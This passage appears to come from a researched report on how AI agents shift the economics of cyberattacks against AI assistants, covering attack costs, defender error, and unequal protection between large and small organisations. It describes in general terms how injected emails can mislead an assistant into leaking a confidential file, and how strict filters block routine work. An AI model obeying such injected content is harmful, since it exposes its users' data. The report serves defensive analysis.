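Computing costs could reduce the provider's advantage. At one cent per email, a company whose 10,000 employees each receive 200 emails a day would spend $20,000 a day on checks, while an attacker could spend the same amount targeting a single executive. CNAS notes that the price of any given level of AI performance has fallen at least tenfold a year, so routine checks should get cheaper. But checks would stay expensive if stopping the newest attacks always takes the newest and most expensive models.

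### The price of a mistake

An attacker can tolerate a low success rate if each attempt takes little work. With 10,000 targets and a success rate of 0.1%, ten attacks succeed on average. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents make this approach practical for tailored attacks, which used to take too much expert work to try on thousands of targets.

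Defenders have less room for error than attackers. CNAS illustrates the danger of automating patches to keep pace with attackers with a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused widespread disruption in July 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that critical industries can't easily adopt AI defenses without standard ways to check the quality of those defenses, a constraint attackers don't share.

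*Certifying Ghosts* cites an experiment that measured part of this difference. In 23 contests between AI agents, the defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. But when defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, their lead was no longer statistically significant. Similarly, in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a system that never patched anything would have come third. Both results support CNAS on this point, although the contest rules set the penalty for a broken service.

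Mistakes can hurt attackers too. A spy who wants one particular secret may lose access for good if their AI agent behaves strangely and alerts the target. Maschmeyer's theory works best for attackers like this, and less well for criminals who don't care whose money or data they steal.

Assistants face both kinds of attacker, but the defender's mistakes are unusually visible to the user. If a filter blocks a real client's email or a policy stops a routine task, the employee notices at once and may turn the protection off. Strict policies can also limit what an assistant gets done even when they make no such errors. FIDES, for example, completed far fewer benchmark tasks than an unprotected agent did. Letting an attack through can do far more harm, especially once the assistant has sent a confidential file, but a provider still can't simply choose the strictest setting.

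A failed email sets an attacker back very little unless the provider notices a pattern and uses the failures to improve its defenses. A large provider is better placed to do this than a single company because it can connect failed attempts against many customers. It is uncertain how much this helps, because attackers can practice some of their attacks on private copies of the assistant, where nobody sees the failures.

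### Unequal protection

The average balance between attackers and defenders can hide large differences among defenders. Murphy and Stone distinguish leading-edge organizations, which have security teams and invest in new defenses, from "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software and struggle to follow basic advice. They cite a UK government survey that shows how common the second group is. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

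Many of these organizations have avoided attack because they weren't worth the trouble. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of yielding data worth $1,000, for an expected return of $10. If the attack takes $200 worth of a skilled person's time, a criminal who wants to make money won't try it. If an AI system can do it for $2, attacking the same target becomes profitable.

Other figures also suggest that attackers have lacked time rather than targets. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* reports that CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, while about 4,000 newly published flaws were rated critical. Some of those 4,000 may have been hard to use or of little value to criminals, but if even a modest share was useful, automated attackers have plenty of known flaws to try before they need to find new ones.

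Large organizations can respond by buying better tools and hiring people to use them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites IBM's finding that organizations with extensive security automation save more than $2 million per breach on average. Part of that saving may come from other strengths, such as better staff and backups, which companies that can afford these tools probably also have.

Healey expects the main benefits of AI defense to go to a "security one percent" and to those who can get protection from large AI companies. That protection would leave out many factory systems, medical devices and home routers, and users would depend on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Maschmeyer, who is more hopeful about defense overall, also expects smaller organizations to suffer most from AI-powered attacks.

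Hosted assistants could narrow part of this gap. A small law firm and a large bank that use the same assistant can get the same retrained model on the same day. But the bank can also hire someone to restrict connectors, label sensitive files and watch for unusual activity, while the law firm may grant broad access because that is the easiest way to make the assistant work. This contrast is an inference from how such organizations manage ordinary software, since there are no good public figures comparing how well they protect their assistants.

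Individuals depend even more on the provider's choices. Few can judge whether an assistant follows a sound security policy, so the default settings largely determine what a misled assistant can access. People who run an assistant such as OpenClaw at home have to choose the model, set the permissions and install updates themselves, and an automated attacker can target their assistants with as little effort as anyone else's.
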